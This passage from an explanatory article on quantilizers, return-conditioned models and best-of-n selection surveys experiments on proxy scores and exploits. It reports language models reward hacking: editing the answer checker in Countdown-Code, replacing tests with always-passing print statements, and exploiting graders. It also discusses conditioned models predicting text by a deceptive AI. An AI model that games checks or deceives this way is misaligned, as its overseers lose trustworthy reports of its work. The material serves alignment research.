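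*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* describes a broader comparison from 2026, covering three simulated robots with three datasets each. Scores are scaled so that random behavior gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The researchers raised the request in small steps, ran each model 30 times per step, and calculated the root-mean-square difference between requested and achieved scores. QT and QCS, two of the models in the table below, also learn to estimate future reward and push their actions toward higher estimates. Q-ALIGN DT is the paper's own method.

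| Model | Average score in ordinary performance tests | Average error in meeting requests | Error for HalfCheetah, medium-quality data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 | 29.2 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 | 28.1 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 | 28.9 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 | 12.4 |

If the requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always scores 50 has an error of 28.9. Three of the four HalfCheetah errors are close to this, and the paper reports that many models for this robot behave much the same whatever the request.

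The high-performing models fail in a way that matters more for safety. On one Walker dataset, QT's error was 63.7, the same as that of a model that scores about 107 whatever the request. QT scored 112.6 on that dataset in the ordinary performance test. According to the paper, methods of this kind often push toward the highest-value actions regardless of the request. The operator can still request a moderate score, but the model optimizes almost as hard as it can.

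One weakness of the error measure is that it also counts requests the model may be unable to meet. Suppose the best run in a dataset scores 45. A model that met every request up to 45 and scored 45 for every higher one would respond perfectly within the data, but its error would be 23.5. On HalfCheetah, Q-ALIGN DT's error of 12.4 is close to the 11.8 of a model that meets every request up to 65.3, Q-ALIGN DT's own score in the performance test, and then stops improving. A difference in the range of requests may also partly explain the conflict with Chen and colleagues, who found that scores on HalfCheetah followed requests almost perfectly.

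In this comparison, the design by Tanaka and colleagues had a smaller error than the Decision Transformer on eight of the nine datasets, but a larger one on the ninth (50.2 compared with 30.9). Operators need to measure the response for each model and dataset, because a design that improves it on one dataset can make it worse on another.

### When a weak response is correct

A model can also respond weakly because the request tells it little. By Bayes' rule,

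P(action | past, R) / P(action | past) = P(R | past, action) / P(R | past)

where R is the requested score. If the past already determines most of the future score, or if the next action hardly affects it, the right-hand side is close to 1 and even an exact predictor would barely change its behavior. Russo's two slot machines with nearly equal payouts are an example.

*Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob* (Wang, 2026) examines how models that predict what people will watch next respond to requests for higher ratings. Each model sees a window of 20 points in a user's history, each labeled with the total rating of the 20 items starting there, and predicts the genre of the next film. Wang raised the labels from the 5th to the 95th percentile, changing either the latest label alone or some earlier ones as well.

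| Labels changed | Rise in the share of crime films predicted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 percentage points |
| 5 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 19.9 |
| 20 | 23.6 |

Changing all 20 labels has a large effect, but it creates an artificial history in which every point is labeled with the same future total. Changing only the latest label leaves the other 19 as evidence about much the same future, since neighboring labels are sums of mostly the same ratings. Neither test matches normal use of a Decision Transformer, where the program sets one request at the start and keeps later ones consistent with it.

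The large response reflected a real pattern in the data. When Wang trained a second model on labels shuffled within each user's history, changing all 20 moved the share of crime films by only 2.1 percentage points. But Wang found no sign that higher requests led to films people liked more. Changing only the latest label raised the average rating of correctly predicted films by 0.004 stars. With data on anime series, changing all 20 labels moved the share of dramas by only 0.03 points. A small network could predict about three quarters of the variation in the anime labels from a summary of the user's history, so the request added little information. Wang used logged choices rather than running the recommender with real users, and picked out crime films after exploring the data. The experiment measures sensitivity to a request and doesn't test top-fraction conditioning.

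### Requests beyond the data

As the request rises, it eventually passes the highest score in the records. Developers often go there deliberately, because they want a model that does better than its data. But a request for a score that never occurs isn't conditioning. Bayes' rule gives

P(τ | R) = P(R | τ) × D(τ) / P(R)

and if no trajectory in the base distribution scores R, both the top and the bottom of the fraction are zero. The formula has no answer.

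Training adjusts the network to predict the recorded actions given the recorded scores, and no record contains the requested score, R. Two networks could therefore fit the records equally well and behave completely differently when asked for R. Rawat describes a request far above the scores in the data as extrapolation, which the training objective doesn't constrain.

In the courier company's records, the highest number of scans is 300. A model asked for 400 might repeat the fraudulent shift, since that is the closest match. It might instead fall back on ordinary shifts, or extend a trend in the data, such as spending less time at each door, until it produces a shift that no driver has worked. Taylor's limit does not constrain any of these outcomes, because the selected fraction q is zero and 1/q is infinite.

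A network that has learned a smooth range of scores may assign a small probability to a score of 400 scans. Requesting 400 then counts as conditioning the network's own base distribution, but this hardly helps. If the probability is one in a billion, the probability ratio can be as high as a billion, and the network has no examples of what leads to 400 scans.

Chen and colleagues found that in the Atari game Seaquest they could request more points than any game in the training data had earned, and they took this as evidence that the model can sometimes extrapolate beyond its data. The Seaquest data were weak, though, and the model's main result was only 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

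Other experiments show that the outcome depends on the type of network. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, used a plain two-layer network that receives the current situation and the requested score as one combined input. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with the Decision Transformer on three sets of Walker data, raising the request past the best score in the data. On the dataset from a robot that was still learning, which consisted mostly of poor runs, the RvS network's score dropped sharply once the request passed a certain point. Its score stayed stable on the two better datasets, and the Decision Transformer's stayed stable on all three.

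Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer was stable because its actions did not have to depend on the request. To test this, they merged each request with its corresponding situation, so that the network had to process the two together. The modified model's score depended strongly on the request and fell quickly when requests went beyond the data. The weak response that makes a Decision Transformer hard to control therefore also protects it from extreme requests. A model that responds well to requests within the data may need some other protection from requests outside it.

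The next table shows the scores when Nguyen and colleagues requested expert performance, which was often far above anything in the data. Random behavior scores 0.

| Dataset | RvS | RvS with modified training | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| HalfCheetah, learning robot | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
| Walker, learning robot | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 |

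Nguyen and colleagues took the runs in the top 5% and raised their score labels by a random amount, enough to bring each label to at least the highest recorded total. They then trained the network to predict the same actions as before. This trains the network to respond to a request somewhat above the highest recorded total by acting like one of the best runs. The result resembles conditioning on the top 5%, but isn't identical, because they also gave high-scoring runs more weight throughout training.

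Q-ALIGN DT responds to extreme requests in nearly the opposite way. It uses a learned estimate of future reward, and its training penalizes the model whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimate. The paper proves, under idealized assumptions, that the model chooses the action with the highest estimated value as the request grows without limit. It presents this as an advantage because the model doesn't behave erratically. But a model that maximizes a learned estimate can exploit errors in it, which is the risk Chen and colleagues thought the Decision Transformer avoided. Knowing that a model handles extreme requests reliably is therefore not enough to tell whether it imitates good runs or maximizes an estimate.

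A request can also move outside the range of the data partway through a run. Suppose an operator asks for 90 points, which is within that range, and the model has earned 10 when it makes a mistake. It now needs 80 more, but no recorded run from a similar position went on to earn more than 60. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists two conditions that rule this out in the theory. The first request must be achievable under the behavior that produced the data, and each later request must equal the previous one minus the points earned.

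Those conditions also prevent the model from beating the best recorded run. Liu and colleagues remove this limit by dropping the second condition. At every step, their method requests the highest score that any recorded run earned from the current situation, which lets the model combine the best parts of different runs. They prove that this method does at least as well as any consistent request. Every request stays within the data, but the model makes a new selection at each step, so the probability ratios can multiply. Taylor's limit for a single selection therefore doesn't apply.

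### Requests defined by rank

An operator who asks for a rank instead of a number can't ask for more than the data contain. Some runs are always in the top 5%, so the training data include examples of a "top 5%" label, although there may be few from any particular situation.

Quark, the method that sorts a model's outputs into bands by reward, comes closest to top-fraction conditioning among the text systems described so far. With K equal bands, asking for the highest band selects the top 1/K of outputs. With five bands, an exact predictor would become a 0.2-quantilizer, and no output could be more than five times as likely as in the pool the predictor learned from. This holds for a single round of sorting and training.

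The robot model from Physical Intelligence uses a different kind of label, which records whether an action did better than a second network predicted. The threshold therefore depends on the robot's situation, and the model selects again at every action. If half of the actions in each situation earned the label, conditioning could make each action at most twice as likely, but these factors, too, can multiply over a run. The company reports a doubled work rate, which is evidence that conditioning on quality can be useful, but the experiment didn't test a quantilizer's limit on whole trajectories.

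### Selecting the best demonstrations

Researchers can test top-fraction selection more directly by training an imitator on only the best runs. With enough data, the imitator should behave the same way as a model conditioned on those runs. Researchers can check this on the key-and-door task by Chen and colleagues, because each run either succeeds or fails.

| Random runs in the data | Successful runs, at 3.1% | Model conditioned on success | Imitator trained only on successes |
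|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 31 | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| 10,000 | about 310 | 94.6% | 95.1% |

The two methods succeed at nearly the same rate, as the derivation predicts. If moves in the grid involve no chance, exact conditioning would succeed every time, so the shortfall from 100% measures the trained model's error. This shortfall is 28 percentage points when the model learns from 31 successes and 5 points when it learns from 310. The same selected fraction of 3.1% can therefore give quite different behavior, depending on the size of the dataset.

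In the robot experiments described earlier, imitators trained on smaller top fractions did better on average, but the effect varied widely between tasks. With data from a learning Hopper, a one-legged robot, the score rose from 27.6 with all the data to 70.6 with the top 10%. With medium-quality HalfCheetah data, the score stayed at about 43. Those runs all came from a single policy, so the best were probably not much better than the rest. On one arm-reaching task, selecting the top 10% lowered the score from 58.4 to 51.0. The smaller amount of training data may have caused this drop. Exploitation can't explain it, because the proxy score and the true value were identical in these tests.

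Carey added the missing element, a proxy score that differs from the true value. He changed three standard tasks and compared quantilizers with an imitator and with a conventional optimizer trained on the proxy score.

| Task | Recorded runs | Proxy score | True value | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Minus one point per step until the car finishes | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
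| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance traveled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for keeping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

People had played all of the recorded runs. The figure of 3,835 for Hopper may be a mistake, since the two players' runs add up to 3,735. For each value of q, Carey ranked the runs by proxy score and trained a network to imitate the top fraction q. The paper's methods section gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but its results show quantilizers with q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, each trained with five random seeds. The values in the results are probably correct, since the discussion also refers to q = 0.01.

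In all three tasks, the optimizer earned a high proxy score but a low true value, and the quantilizers achieved a higher true value. In the pinball task, the size of this advantage depends partly on the penalty, which the experimenter sets.

The comparison with imitation was less encouraging. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger q improved little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Only Video Pinball satisfied the conditions for Taylor's guarantee.

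Carey attributes the Hopper result to the quality of the selected runs. Among human players, leaning forward went with better performance, so the runs with the most lean were also better by the true measure. The optimizer leaned much further than the players and fell. Quantilizers are supposed to exploit this pattern, in which a score is informative across ordinary behavior but becomes misleading outside that range.

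The other two results may reflect the amount of data more than the proxy score. At q = 0.01, the imitator had nine runs to learn from in Mountain Car and about four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, the proxy score also showed no clear trend as q fell. Lowering q hadn't made the trained model select more strongly even on the score used for the ranking, so that experiment couldn't show whether stronger selection leads to more exploitation.

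Carey's experiments therefore support quantilizers over full optimization but don't show which value of q is best. The theory predicts that if the demonstrations contain rare exploits, the true value will rise as q falls and then drop. In Hopper, the smallest q tested did best, so the experiment didn't reach the drop, if there is one.

### Best-of-n with a learned reward model

Gao and colleagues did find a turning point, using best-of-n sampling, which is related to top-fraction conditioning but doesn't require a model trained on scores. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true value. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They had a language model generate many answers, used a small reward model to select the best one,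 and scored that answer with the large model.

The strength of selection varied widely. The last column of the table gives the top fraction of answers that has the same average rank as the answer best-of-n selects.

| n | KL divergence in nats | Top fraction with the same average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 18% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.2% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.003% |

As n increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the true score with the curve

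R(d) = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

Here α sets the initial gain, and β determines how fast the gain shrinks. This form was chosen using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested on an experiment that went up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

The curve peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α / β. Since d is the square root of KL, the gain disappears at four times the KL of the peak. If the peak is at 2 nats, the best n is about 19, and best-of-n becomes worse than a single answer when n exceeds about 8,100. An operator who overshoots the best n by a factor of two or three would lose little.

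The turning point depended on the reward model. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL. They tried only these two sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation, so the result may not extend to current models.

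They also trained language models on the same kinds of reward model with reinforcement learning. For a given proxy score, the two methods gave fairly similar true scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the true score at any given KL. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

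Best-of-n keeps every probability ratio at or below n, so these experiments show that a limit on the ratio doesn't prevent the true value from falling. Nor does it give a useful warning here. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that ordinary answers averaged zero on both the proxy and the true measure, which makes the average hidden cost zero as well. Taylor's simplest formula would then allow no hidden cost at any n, but it assumes that hidden cost is never negative, and these reward models underrate some answers and overrate others. A valid limit has to count only the overrated answers:

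average hidden cost ≤ n × (average overrating across all ordinary answers)

If overrating averaged 0.1 on a scale where true scores have a standard deviation of 1, the limit would be 1 at n = 10 and 100 at n = 1,000. A limit of 100 is far too large to help choose n. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak much more precisely with their fitted curve, but only because they had a measure of the true value to fit it to.

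## Repeated rounds of conditioning and retraining

A single round of conditioning can only select from behavior the model already produces. To go beyond that behavior, developers can run the model, add the new runs to its training data, retrain it and repeat. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* recommends a loop like this, in which the operator requests a percentile of past scores and raises the number as the scores improve. The essay builds on the online decision transformer, which learns first from a fixed set of records and then from its own runs. Developers who filter a language model's answers can likewise repeat the filtering with each retrained model.

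### How mild steps add up

Suppose the model predicts exactly and its new runs replace all the old data after each round. Each round starts from the distribution that the last one produced and can multiply a trajectory's probability by 1/q again. After k rounds, the largest possible probability ratio, relative to the original base distribution, is

(1/q)ᵏ

If each trajectory has a fixed score and there are no ties, k rounds of conditioning on the top fraction q and retraining give the same result as conditioning once on the top fraction qᵏ.

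| Rounds | Largest ratio, top half each time | Largest ratio, top 5% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10 trillion |

Best-of-n sampling compounds in the same way, so five rounds of best-of-9 with exact retraining are equivalent to a single round of best-of-59,049. That is close to the largest n Gao and colleagues tried.

Over k rounds, Taylor's limit on average hidden cost rises from E_D[c]/q to E_D[c]/qᵏ. At the courier company, after one round at q = 0.05, one shift in 50 is fraudulent and drivers deliver 142 parcels on average. The fraudulent shifts still have the highest scores, so they make up 40% of the top 5% in the second round (breaking ties at random) and all of the top 5% in the third. Average deliveries fall to 91 after the second round and 10 after the third, while average scans rise from 148 to 207 and then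 to 300.

This compounding requires a rising standard unless outcomes depend on luck. If the company keeps asking for at least 145 scans, every shift meets the condition after the first round, and further rounds change nothing. When outcomes depend on luck, further rounds keep changing the policy even if the standard is fixed. In Russo's example of two nearly equal slot machines, where one round barely changed the policy, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better machine by about 1.02, so after 230 rounds the model chooses it 99% of the time. Repeated rounds therefore remove both the excessive caution of a single round and the protection it provided.

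### Refreshing after every step

A training run consists of many small adjustments to a network's parameters, called gradient steps. In a round of success conditioning, the developer collects runs from the current model, keeps the successful ones and takes many gradient steps toward imitating them. Russo asks what happens if the developer collects fresh runs after every step instead. Write ρ for the model's chance of success and ℓ for its average error in predicting the actions in successful runs. At the moment when the runs are fresh,

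−∇ℓ = ∇ρ / ρ

where ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity increases fastest as the parameters change. The proof is short. Conditioning on success gives each successful run a weight of 1/ρ and each failed run a weight of zero. The step that best imitates the weighted runs is then the step that REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, takes to increase the chance of success. The two differ only in the size of the step. If success has a probability of 5%, the imitation step is 20 times as large for the same learning rate.

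Success conditioning that refreshes its data after every gradient step is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward. If the developer keeps the data fixed, training approaches the conditioned policy for those data and stops there. For text generated from a single prompt, that policy keeps every probability ratio at or below 1/q. An operator can't infer this limit just from knowing that a system learns by imitation, because the limit also depends on how often the system replaces its data.

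Each exact round at least maintains the chance of success, but Russo leaves open where repeated rounds lead. Progress could stall, because nothing makes the model try actions it has stopped taking. An exact model would also never produce a trajectory with zero probability in the original data, so new behavior has to come from prediction errors or deliberate randomness. Marks notes that a less accurate model explores more widely and may improve faster, but is also more likely to do things no person would have done.

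### One exploit among 10,000 runs

Marks and the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed in 2022 about how quickly an online model would adopt an exploit it discovered by accident. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks argues that new behavior may take a long time to become common. An exploit would at first look unusual to the model even if it scored extremely well, so people would have time to notice it and give negative feedback. He accepts that a model kept online long enough could come to treat deception or exploitation as normal.

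In a comment on the essay, gwern objected that a system with a model of its environment can change strategy after a single example. Psychologists test for this by moving the reward in a T-shaped maze. A mouse that has learned the layout can go straight to the new location after finding the reward there once, but a mouse acting from habit keeps returning to the old one for a while. According to gwern, larger networks seem to do more of this planning, and one that understands language could learn of an exploit just by reading about it.

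Marks replied with an example. A model has 10,000 stored episodes, one of which is an exploit that scored far higher than the rest, and the operator asks for the top 5%. Of those 500 episodes, 499 are honest. A model that always used the exploit would predict those 499 very badly, so training should make the exploit only slightly more likely.

gwern answered that a network trained by gradient steps doesn't know the exact distribution of stored scores. Suppose its scores have averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and then one run scores 10,000. The network should conclude that it was wrong about the whole distribution and that the 95th percentile may be near 10,000. Its behavior would then switch immediately.

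In Marks's design, however, a program, not the network, calculates the target percentile from the stored episodes, and one extreme score among 10,000 hardly moves the 95th percentile. Marks stresses that the network then imitates the past episodes that reached the target. This answers gwern's numerical example, but only if the network learns to do what it is trained to do. A network like QT, which scored close to its best on one dataset whatever the operator requested, might adopt an exploit much faster than Marks expects.

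A calculation shows how fast an exact model would adopt it. The exploit begins as one run in 10,000 and always ranks at the top. Each round, the model conditions on the top 5% of the stored runs and produces 10,000 new ones, which replace the old. By the δ/q formula, the exploit's share of the new runs is

0.2%, 4%, 80%, 100%

The first round supports Marks, since only about 20 of the 10,000 new runs use the exploit. But the share grows 20-fold each round, and by the third round most runs use it. A person who checked 100 random runs would have an 18% chance of seeing the exploit after the first round and a 98% chance after the second. So people would have time to intervene, but only if they checked after every round and recognized the exploit.

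Replacing the data more gradually doesn't necessarily help. Suppose 1,000 new runs replace 1,000 randomly chosen old ones before each update. The exploit's share of the stored runs then grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9, per update. After six updates the share exceeds 5%, and the conditioned model uses only the exploit. This takes 6,000 new runs, compared with 30,000 when all the data is replaced at once, because selection happens more often with smaller batches.

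Gwern also worried that an exploit might hit a requested score more reliably than honest work, which made cheating five times as likely in the courier example. If luck determines which honest shifts reach 145, this factor applies again in every round. A cheat that starts at odds of one in 10,000 then becomes more common than honest work in the sixth round. Requesting 140 to 150 scans reduces the factor to 1.25 and delays this until the 42nd round. An exploit can therefore become more common than honest work without ever earning an unusually high score.

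### How much human data stops the growth

Marks suggests always drawing a fixed part of the training data, for instance half, from the original human runs. Let h be this human share, and suppose that the human runs contain no exploits. If the model used the exploit in a share s of its latest runs, the exploit makes up (1 − h)s of the new training data. Conditioning on the top fraction q then gives

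next share = (1 − h) × s / q, up to a maximum of 100%

The exploit spreads if (1 − h)/q is greater than 1. It declines only if the human share, h, exceeds 1 − q, which is 95% for a top-5% condition.

| Round | No human data | 50% human data | 97% human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.04% |

If half the data stays human, the exploit's growth per round falls from 20-fold to 10-fold, but it still takes over in the fourth round. This mixture prevents growth only if the operator asks for the top 50% or a larger fraction.

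Above the threshold, there is a limit on the probability ratio that holds for any number of rounds. If M is the largest ratio relative to the human data, each round changes it to at most (h + (1 − h)M)/q. Starting from human behavior, M can never exceed

h / (h + q − 1)

At q = 5% and h = 97%, this is 48.5, compared with 20 for a single round. The extra safety removes most of the reason for running the loop. By Taylor's theorem, no strategy with a largest ratio of 48.5 has a higher average score than conditioning once on the top 2.1% of the human data, so with exact models the operator could score at least as well with that single request. The loop can do better only by producing something new, and a limit based on the human data is little evidence of whether new behavior is safe.

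Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, find the same threshold for image generators that learn from images selected by users of earlier generators. In each round, a user sees K images and picks one, favoring those with higher rewards, so no image can become K times as likely. They prove that a generator trained only on the selected images ends up producing only images with the highest reward the original generator could reach. If the training data also include original images, the KL divergence stays bounded as long as the ratio of selected to original images is below 1/(K − 1), or equivalently, when originals make up more than 1 − 1/K of the data. This is the threshold 1 − q with q = 1/K.

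Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on small pictures of ten kinds of object. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures, kept 2,500 and retrained on those. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any label, the mix of objects became steadily more uneven, although the reward wasn't designed to favor any kind. When original pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose.

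If each of the 2,500 pictures was chosen from a group of 20, the theorem would require more than 95% original data. That threshold guarantees safety against an exploit that always wins. Two thirds was probably enough because most pictures earned similar rewards, so selection was much weaker than it could have been.

### Exploits in repeated training

Recent experiments on exploits in language models mostly use policy-gradient training, which, by Russo's identity, is close to success conditioning with very frequent refreshes. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle that required combining several numbers to reach a target. The models could also edit the program that checked their answers. The proxy score was whether an answer passed the check, and the true value was whether the calculation was correct.

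In one experiment, researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, kept the 15,599 that passed, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. About 1.2% of the kept solutions had passed by cheating. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning on the proxy score. Only two of eight models had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning, but others also did after it, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems in the final test. Llama 3.1-8B had the same training but almost never cheated.

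Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B's cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 78% of the problems correctly, more than with any other remedy Khalifa and colleagues tried. In another test, they fine-tuned models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama 3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time in all three cases, and the starting share affected only how soon it reached that rate. This resembles the calculation above, where making an exploit 20 times rarer delays it by one round. For Qwen2.5-3B, however, the model fine-tuned on 5% cheats also ended up cheating the least, about 19% of the time.

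Exact conditioning can't explain the growth from 1.2% to 96%, because conditioning on "pass" doesn't favor a cheat that passes over an honest solution that passes. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, state the general result that when the reward is pass or fail, an exact filter leaves the proportions among accepted answers to each problem unchanged, however many times it runs. The exploit can become more common overall, but only because failed answers disappear.

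One experiment used a tiny network trained on 64 multiplication problems to see how real training departs from this. For each problem, the checking program accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training lowered this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share averaged 16% after training and varied widely between runs. Tripling the learning rate raised the share by 60 percentage points.

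This happened because all the problems shared one network. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem also makes it more likely on others, while training on problems where it is rejected makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered. They suggest that this may explain results like those from *Countdown-Code*, where rewriting the checking program works on every problem, but they haven't tested this on large models. If they are right, the formula for exact conditioning overestimates the spread of exploits that work on only a few problems and can greatly underestimate the spread of those that work on all of them.

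The speed of adoption in these experiments partly supports both Marks and gwern. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that could rewrite the tests used to check their code. In about the first ten training steps, they often tried this but wrote tests that their own code couldn't pass, and then returned to honest attempts. From around step 25, they began replacing the tests with simple print statements that always passed, and this behavior soon dominated. The early attempts gave the kind of warning that Marks hoped for, but an operator who saw them fade could easily have concluded that the problem had solved itself. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained on coding tasks without an added safeguard also exploited the grader reliably once they had discovered how, doing so in 49.8% of responses under the instructions used in training.

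Repetition doesn't always make exploitation worse. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's preferences and a language model then trains on its scores. Each round retrained the reward model on all the preference data so far and restarted the language model from its original version. The gap between the proxy score and a stand-in for the true value narrowed from round to round, though by less in later rounds. Restarting prevents the probability ratios from multiplying, because every round selects from the same base distribution. The new preference data can also correct the score on behavior that earlier rounds made common, whereas a fixed score would lead later rounds to select that behavior again.

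## Whether the starting behavior can be trusted

Taylor's guarantee limits only how much conditioning can multiply the harm in ordinary behavior. At q = 5%, conditioning can multiply that harm by up to 20, so ordinary behavior has to be about 20 times safer than the operator needs the final system to be. When ordinary behavior comes from a trained network instead of people, it includes the network's guesses about situations and authors that the training data didn't specify.

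### Why more power brings more risk

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model trained on human text and told that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish some task. Taking one sample is about as safe as trusting such a person, except that the model might imitate someone who only thinks they are good. The sample is also no more powerful than that person would be. The model is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution.

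To get better work, the operator can tell the model that the writer is extremely capable, or draw many samples and keep the best. Both methods make unusual authors more likely. In Jermyn's example, a demanding request for biology research might produce the work of a biologist better than any now alive, or of a known expert on the best day of their career. It might also produce the work of a deceptive AI posing as a good human biologist. Even a well-meaning human expert could invent something that makes pandemics easier to engineer. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer has little advantage over its underlying model, because it gains power only by moving away from behavior that people have reason to trust.

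Conditioning on success makes a system more powerful and less safe, but how much less safe depends on how much rarer catastrophes are than apparent solutions. Suppose one sample in 1,000 appears to solve a problem and one in a billion is catastrophic. Conditioning on an apparent solution raises the rate of apparent solutions from 0.1% to 100%, and the risk of catastrophe to at most one in a million. Many operators would accept that. If only one sample in a billion appeared to solve the problem, the risk of catastrophe after conditioning could be as high as 100%.

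A commenter on Jermyn's essay replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, not to make generative models safer, and that this applies when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. This is a fair answer to Jermyn's comparison, but only if the training distribution is safe. The commenter thought the trade-off between safety and filtering mattered less than the possibility that the distribution was unsafe from the start.

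Another commenter suggested reaching a high standard gradually, through repeated retraining. Jermyn thought this was better than asking directly for superhuman work, but that a continuous path could plausibly lead from an average person to a very dangerous model.

### Better work and its likely author

A model that predicts text well has to infer where the text came from, partly from its quality. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, illustrate this with a request for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, two outstanding people would most likely have played such a game, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. They expect the same shift in other fields as AI systems improve, so that a model asked for excellent research becomes increasingly likely to predict what an AI would write.

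Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If a is the share of texts that AI systems wrote, then

P(AI author | good) = a × P(good | AI) / [a × P(good | AI) + (1 − a) × P(good | human)]

The numbers below are invented for illustration and assume that AI systems wrote one text in 1,000.

| Human texts that meet the standard | AI texts that meet it | Selected fraction q | Share with an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
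| All | All | 100% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 0.16% | 38% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30% | 0.03% | 97% |

The AI share rises in every row because the chance of meeting the standard falls much faster for human texts than for AI texts. The starting share also matters. If AI systems had written 10% of the texts, a request that one human text in ten could meet would already produce an AI-written text half the time.

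An AI author isn't necessarily harmful. If one AI author in ten were deceptive and wrote as well as the others, the share of deceptive authors in the last row would be 9.7%, and a stronger request could not raise it above 10%. The danger therefore depends on what kinds of AI the model predicts will exist. Hubinger and colleagues conclude from this that predicting the future is safe mainly if the future was going to be safe anyway.

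They also point out that the training data need not contain any text by a dangerous AI. The model only has to assign some probability to such an AI existing and writing the requested text. An operator could try to lower that probability by describing a world where AI progress has stalled, for instance after a disaster at the factories that make chips. But a sufficiently capable AI that already existed could fake the evidence for that description, so the operator can't push the probability below the model's estimate that one already exists. Suppose that estimate is one in a million. If a request would otherwise have a one in 1,000 chance of being met, the model then produces the dangerous AI's text about 0.1% of the time. For a one-in-a-million request it does so half the time, and for a one-in-a-billion request almost always.

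This has the same form as the δ/q formula for a rare exploit, but δ is now the probability that the language model assigns to a text's author being a deceptive AI. Nobody can measure that by counting, the way the courier company can count fraudulent shifts in its records.

Drawing more samples to find out can add risk. Hubinger and colleagues calculate that if each sample independently has a probability p of coming from a deceptive author, the operator can draw only about 1/p samples before expecting one from such an author. If the model instead assigns probability 0 or 1 to such authors existing, and only the operator is unsure, the samples will be all safe or all unsafe, and drawing more adds no risk.

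The direct evidence for this argument is thin. Hubinger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, and the model ended the article by attributing it to "an AI writer". They note that the model's additional training might have biased it toward calling itself an AI. The argument also applies less directly to a model trained on logs from known human players, because recorded human runs can satisfy a request for the top 5%. It applies most strongly when an operator asks for text better than anything people have written. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against asking for better work than the model can produce, since this makes an AI author more likely without improving the work.

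### What an imitator does in new situations

Even if a trustworthy person produced every record, a network trained on those records may do things the person never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* explains why, using an idealized imitator that applies Bayes' rule to every computable hypothesis about the person. The imitator initially gives simpler hypotheses more weight, halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it.

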